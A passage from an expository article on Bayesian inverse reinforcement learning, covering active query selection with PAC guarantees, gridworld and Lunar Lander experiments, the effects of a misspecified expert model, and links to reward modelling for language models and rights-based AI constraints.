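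While the learner is still asking questions, it uses an apprentice policy that picks the action most likely to be the best, even if another action has a higher average return. In the example with the gambles, this policy would choose a gamble, because the safe action is never the best. The learner uses this policy only to select questions, and doing so ensures that a demonstration can either confirm the current choice or count against it.

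The estimate again uses samples from the posterior, this time of Q-values. The learner works out the classes for each sample and groups the samples whose classes all match. It then simulates an expert from each sample and compares the average probability of the expert's actions within that sample's group with the average over all samples. If every sample is in its own group, the result is the same as for Reward-EIG. This can easily happen in a large grid, where hundreds of classes have to match. In the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues suggest using only the classes for states near the trajectory, which would make the groups larger.

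PAC-EIG treats every state as equally important, even those the apprentice rarely visits. A weighted version, νPAC-EIG, multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less.

### A bound on the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues proved that PAC-EIG reaches a PAC policy after a finite expected number of questions. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect experts. With a perfect expert, seeing one action in each state is enough to determine the best policy. With a Boltzmann-rational expert, any one action could be a mistake. The proof has three steps:

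1. If no policy meets the PAC condition, there is a state where the apprentice's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more. Here |S| is the number of states. The reason is that a large total regret requires a large immediate regret somewhere, and one of the |S| states must account for at least an equal share of the probability.
2. In that state, the apprentice's action also has a reasonable chance of being the best. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so seeing the expert act there brings at least a certain minimum of information.
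3. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives Theorem 2. The expected number of questions is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where |A| is the number of actions and h is an upper limit on the initial uncertainty about the classes. With three classes, h is at most log(3)|S||A|(|A| − 1).

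An eight-by-eight grid with the settings from the experiments has |S| = 64, |A| = 5, β = 2 and (1 − γ)ε = 0.01. If δ is 0.1, the initial uncertainty is at most about 1,406 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the guaranteed average gain from each question is only about 10⁻¹⁰ nats. The bound is therefore about 1.5 × 10¹³ questions, while the experiments stopped after 150.

The number is so large partly because actions of nearly equal value are hard to tell apart. If two actions differ in value by 0.01 and β is 2, the expert picks the better one 50.5% of the time. The difference from an even split would reach two standard errors only after about 40,000 observations. Most decisions in a random grid are not this close. The rest comes from worst-case assumptions at every step of the proof, and Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight.

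The bound is useless for planning how many demonstrations to collect, but it shows that learning can't stall. Until the PAC condition is met, some question is still worth asking, and PAC-EIG will not keep asking about the jail forever. The bound also grows only polynomially in the number of states and actions. The guarantee is about the learner's own posterior, so it depends on the model of the expert being right.

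It also applies only to the world in which the expert gave the demonstrations. Choosing starting states well can't remove the ambiguity that remains when all the data come from one environment. The workshop paper's definitions also allowed the learner to choose the transition probabilities, but its experiments varied only the starting state. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed that option by having the learner choose from a fixed set of environments that share a reward function but have different dynamics. They also assume a noisy expert, and they proved that after an initial round of sampling every environment, the apprentice's worst loss across the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

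In tests with 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues found that a learner that actively chose mazes from the start performed as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The active learner often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that all the squares the expert could reach were equally good. Behaviour in the jail is just as random, but the learner can't learn anything from it because every action there leads to the same place.

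### Results in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested their scores on three types of grid, with 16 random versions of each. The experts were simulated Boltzmann-rational agents, and the learner was given their β. In the grid with the jail, Reward-EIG and the regret-based score both led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions, while action entropy again led the learner to ask only about the jail.

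The ten-by-ten grids had a random reward in every square but only two possible starting states, which made much of the grid nearly irrelevant to the apprentice. The learner asked for one action at a time. By step 50, νPAC-EIG had reached zero true regret and a policy whose regret was below 0.1 with 90% probability. Theorem 2 gives a bound of about 9 × 10¹² questions for plain PAC-EIG on a grid of this size, with β = 4 as in the experiment. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so νPAC-EIG's advantage came from weighting states by how often the apprentice visits them. Bajgar and colleagues write that most of their analysis can extend to the weighted version, but their theorems cover only the plain one.

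In the eight-by-eight grids, episodes could start in any square. When the learner asked for single actions, the new scores did better than random questions and both entropy-based scores, and about as well as ActiveVaR. Reward-EIG and the regret-based scores performed about equally well on both aims, probably because nearly every square matters to the apprentice when it can start anywhere. Action entropy helped at first, but its results mostly stopped improving after about 50 questions because it kept choosing states with several equally good actions. Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR "a strong option" despite the two-state example.

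In all these experiments, choosing the question took almost no time compared with updating the posterior. The learner reran its sampler from scratch after every answer, which took about five seconds in the jail grid and up to five minutes in the ten-by-ten grids. A human expert would have to wait that long between questions, and larger problems would take longer.

### Active learning with QVIRL

QVIRL, the faster approximate method from 2026, removes much of this obstacle. It also provides the uncertainty about Q-values that these acquisition functions need and AVRIL lacks. To include AVRIL in the comparison, Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and compute the Q-values for each sample, which is too slow for larger problems.

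Bajgar and colleagues first compared QVIRL, AVRIL and ValueWalk on random gridworlds. Each learner used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states and received a five-step demonstration from each. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after ten demonstrations. They suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty did not change enough in response to new data for it to find informative starting states.

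The second test used a modified version of Lunar Lander in which an episode could begin from any chosen state. QVIRL started with one full demonstration. It then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate states and received ten steps of expert behaviour from there. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than choosing at random.

This was the first of Bajgar's active-learning experiments outside a small grid. It did not test the PAC-EIG score, and random choice was the only baseline. The candidate states came from the expert's own flights, so they would include few of the dangerous situations that a skilled pilot avoids.

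## What the methods assume about people, and how they bear on alignment

All the experts in the QVIRL experiments were computer programs, including the pilot in the Lunar Lander tests. For the gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues computed the optimal Q-values and drew the expert's actions from the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. For Lunar Lander and Highway, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning and applied the formula to its Q-values, with β = 3 and β = 5. The Atari experts were near-optimal pretrained networks, again with Boltzmann noise. The experts in the PAC paper were also simulated and Boltzmann-rational. For ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues generated the grid demonstrations themselves and reused Chan and van der Schaar's set-up for the control tasks.

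Simulated experts are useful for testing inference, because researchers can compare the inferred reward with the true one. But they can't show whether people behave as the formula predicts. To learn from a real person, the methods would need several things to be true:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational, and so makes only random mistakes.
- The learner knows the person's β and discount rate γ.
- A single, unchanging reward function lies behind all the demonstrations.
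- The prior gives a reasonable probability to the true reward, as it did by construction in the random grids.
- In the active-learning theory, the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly.

ValueWalk can relax the last of these. In an appendix, Bajgar and colleagues describe a version that samples transition probabilities alongside Q-values. It adds a prior over these probabilities and treats the observed moves between states as evidence about them.

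### Confident and wrong

Suppose a driver habitually follows the car in front too closely and would regret it on reflection. A learner that assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational cannot represent this as a bad habit. It can treat an occasional short gap as a random error, but if short gaps are the norm, it will infer that the driver prefers them.

When a learner's model of a person is wrong, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two actions, one of which is better by 1, and pick the worse one 60% of the time out of habit. The learner assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds on which action is better. Under the Boltzmann formula, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen action by e, or about 2.7. After 100 choices, split 60 to 40, the odds are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one, in favour of the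 worse action.

The PAC guarantee fails in the same way, because it concerns the probability of high regret under the learner's own posterior. In this example, the posterior would assign a probability close to 1 to the policy having no regret, and the learner would stop making queries. Its actual regret would be 1 every time it faced the choice.

### A test with the wrong β

In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong β. They picked four values that produced clearly different behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal, and created an expert with each. They then trained QVIRL on each expert's demonstrations, assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this for 30 random seeds, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the expert did.

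With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. The pattern changed with the amount of data, but Bajgar and colleagues concluded that, overall, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was better than overestimating it.

A small calculation with the same two actions suggests why. An expert whose true β is 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time. After seeing a single choice, a learner that assumes β = 3 will be 95% sure which action is better, but it will be wrong 38% of the time. If we swap the two values, the learner will be only 62% sure but right 95% of the time. Overestimating β makes the learner treat noise as strong evidence, while underestimating it mostly makes the learner slower to become confident.

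Bajgar and colleagues propose inferring β from the demonstrations along with the Q-values. Doubling the rewards and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so the prior would have to determine the scale, and the estimate of β would depend partly on how large the designer expected rewards to be. The experiment does not test the larger assumption that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational, because all four experts were.

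### Which errors a reward inference tolerates

Joar Skalse, who wrote his Oxford doctoral thesis on this subject, studied the larger assumption mathematically with Alessandro Abate, who co-authored three of Bajgar's four papers on IRL. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they asked what a learner would infer from unlimited data if its model of the expert were wrong.

Some of their results support Bajgar's choice of the Boltzmann model over the perfect experts of earlier theory. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies even if the real expert's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, provided that the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. For instance, the expert could pick the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, however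 much was at stake. A learner that assumes a flawless expert has no such guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

But getting the best actions right is a fairly weak standard. The learner would infer that every mistake by the 40-30-30 expert was equally bad, about 0.29 worse than the best action if β = 1, even if some of them were disastrous. Skalse and Abate also considered a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Under that standard, β is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong without doing harm, because a wrong β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number.

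An error in β is more harmful to the PAC guarantee, because the guarantee uses a fixed threshold ε measured in units of reward. Neither group of papers draws this connection. If the learner's β is four times too high, then with unlimited data it will infer differences between Q-values that are a quarter of their true size. A policy with a true regret of 0.4 will appear to have a regret of 0.1.

The discount rate is a more serious problem. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount rate γ can't be sure of inferring the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that even a nearly correct γ can give a large error, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically,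 to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However close the assumed γ is to the true one, there are cases where the error is about 0.5 or more. They proved the same for transition probabilities.

The three-by-three grid shows how this can happen. As before, the original rewards are 10 at the exit, −30 at the unsafe square and 0 elsewhere. Adding Φ = −200 everywhere gives a second set of rewards: −190 at the exit, −50 at the unsafe square and −20 elsewhere. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell the two sets apart, whatever it observes. Suppose that the person's true γ is 0.89:

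| | Walk to the exit | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of rewards, γ = 0.9 | −193.4 | −200.0 |
| Second set of rewards, γ = 0.89 | −187.0 | −181.8 |

With γ = 0.89, a person with the second set of rewards would never leave, while one with the original rewards would still head for the exit. The change of 0.01 matters because the −200 no longer cancels exactly, and the remainder is larger than the rewards the person cares about.

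This is a worst case, and a prior can make it improbable. Under the ValueWalk paper's prior for this grid, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, a reward of −190 is 19 standard deviations from the mean. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those that remain. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack.

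Whether the error does harm also depends on the purpose of the inference. If the apprentice acts in the same grid and plans with the same wrong γ of 0.9, it will still walk to the exit, and the error will do no harm. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitating an expert from finding out what the expert wants, and they direct their criticism at the second use. The second use also matters most if a machine is to apply what it has learned in new situations.

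### Changing the model of the expert

A Bayesian can reply that Bayes' rule does not require a Boltzmann-rational expert. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues point out that each model of the expert gives a different likelihood function. They mention experts who are rational except for occasional lapses, and various models of irrationality. They also say the framework can be extended to cases where the model is only partly known.

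Other researchers have tried this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe work on experts who, as people often seem to, discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. They also cite an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that improving the model reduces them.

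The reply doesn't say where the right model would come from. One could learn it from behaviour, together with the reward. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that prefers simple explanations can't reliably do this from behaviour alone, because some of the explanations that fit are useless. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. They might like tea more by 1 and have a β of 1, or they might like coffee more by 1 and have a β of −1, and so tend to pick the drink they enjoy less. Both explanations fit equally well, however many more choices between tea and coffee we observe. Something else has to rule out the second explanation, such as a prior belief that people usually try to get what they want.

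Modelling a less idealized expert would probably also take more computation, though Bajgar's papers don't discuss this. ValueWalk and QVIRL are fast because the likelihood depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-values. An expert who has false beliefs about the world, or who plans only two steps ahead, acts on different Q-values. To score a candidate reward, the learner would have to compute what that expert would do, which could require the repeated planning that both methods avoid.

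### What the papers claim for alignment

In the PAC paper's impact statement, Bajgar and colleagues say they want to help AI systems learn people's preferences and values more reliably. They call IRL a promising way to infer preferences, and argue that areas such as driving and robotics need formal guarantees as well as good average performance. In the QVIRL paper, they say that safe and beneficial AI must be able to learn human preferences and act on them, and they present QVIRL as a step towards using Bayesian IRL on larger problems. They do not claim to have shown that the methods recover real people's values.

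Developers of language models mostly use other sources of information about what people want. They write down principles for how a model should behave, and they train reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers. A reward model usually learns from comparisons of two answers, made by people or by other AI systems. The standard assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

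where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and β = 1, so some of the same problems arise. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a question changes nothing. And if the judges consistently favour long or flattering answers, the reward model will learn to reward length and flattery, just as the learner in the driving example concluded that the driver liked short gaps.

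Bayesian IRL differs from the usual ways of training language models mainly in its data and its treatment of uncertainty. Developers train language models on demonstrations too, in the form of example answers, but the model usually copies them without inferring a reward. Written principles can cover dangerous situations that nobody would want to demonstrate, though someone has to interpret the principles. Demonstrations can reveal trade-offs that people find hard to put into words, such as how much speed a driver will give up for comfort. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, whereas Bayesian IRL would also estimate how uncertain that score is.

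QVIRL would not be straightforward to apply to a language model, because its approximation for the best Q-value works through the actions one at a time. Lunar Lander has four actions and Highway has five, but a language model typically chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands, so the approximation would be very slow.

Other groups have applied Bayesian IRL to language models. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, adapted AVRIL to learn rewards for the intermediate steps of an answer as well as for the whole answer. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a language model's outputs to infer a distribution over the possible objectives it had been trained to pursue, and used the uncertainty to flag prompts where the inferred objective was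 unreliable. The "expert" in that work is a machine, so the assumptions about human behaviour matter less.

### Rights as constraints

Bajgar has also written about limits on AI behaviour that would not have to be inferred from demonstrations. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), he and the legal scholar Jan Horenovsky argue that AI systems need general principles for recognising and avoiding harm if they are to be safe in new situations. The principles should be widely enough accepted to support binding regulation and specific enough for engineers to implement. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose negative human rights as a possible foundation for both international regulation and technical safety constraints. These rights require others to refrain from acts such as killing or torture.

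Bajgar's IRL papers do not build on this proposal, but the two could be combined. A machine could learn a person's preferences from demonstrations and pursue them only through actions that respect other people's rights. These limits would hold even if the machine had misread the person, or if the person wanted something harmful. The machine would still need to recognise when an action would violate a right, and it might have to learn that from people too.
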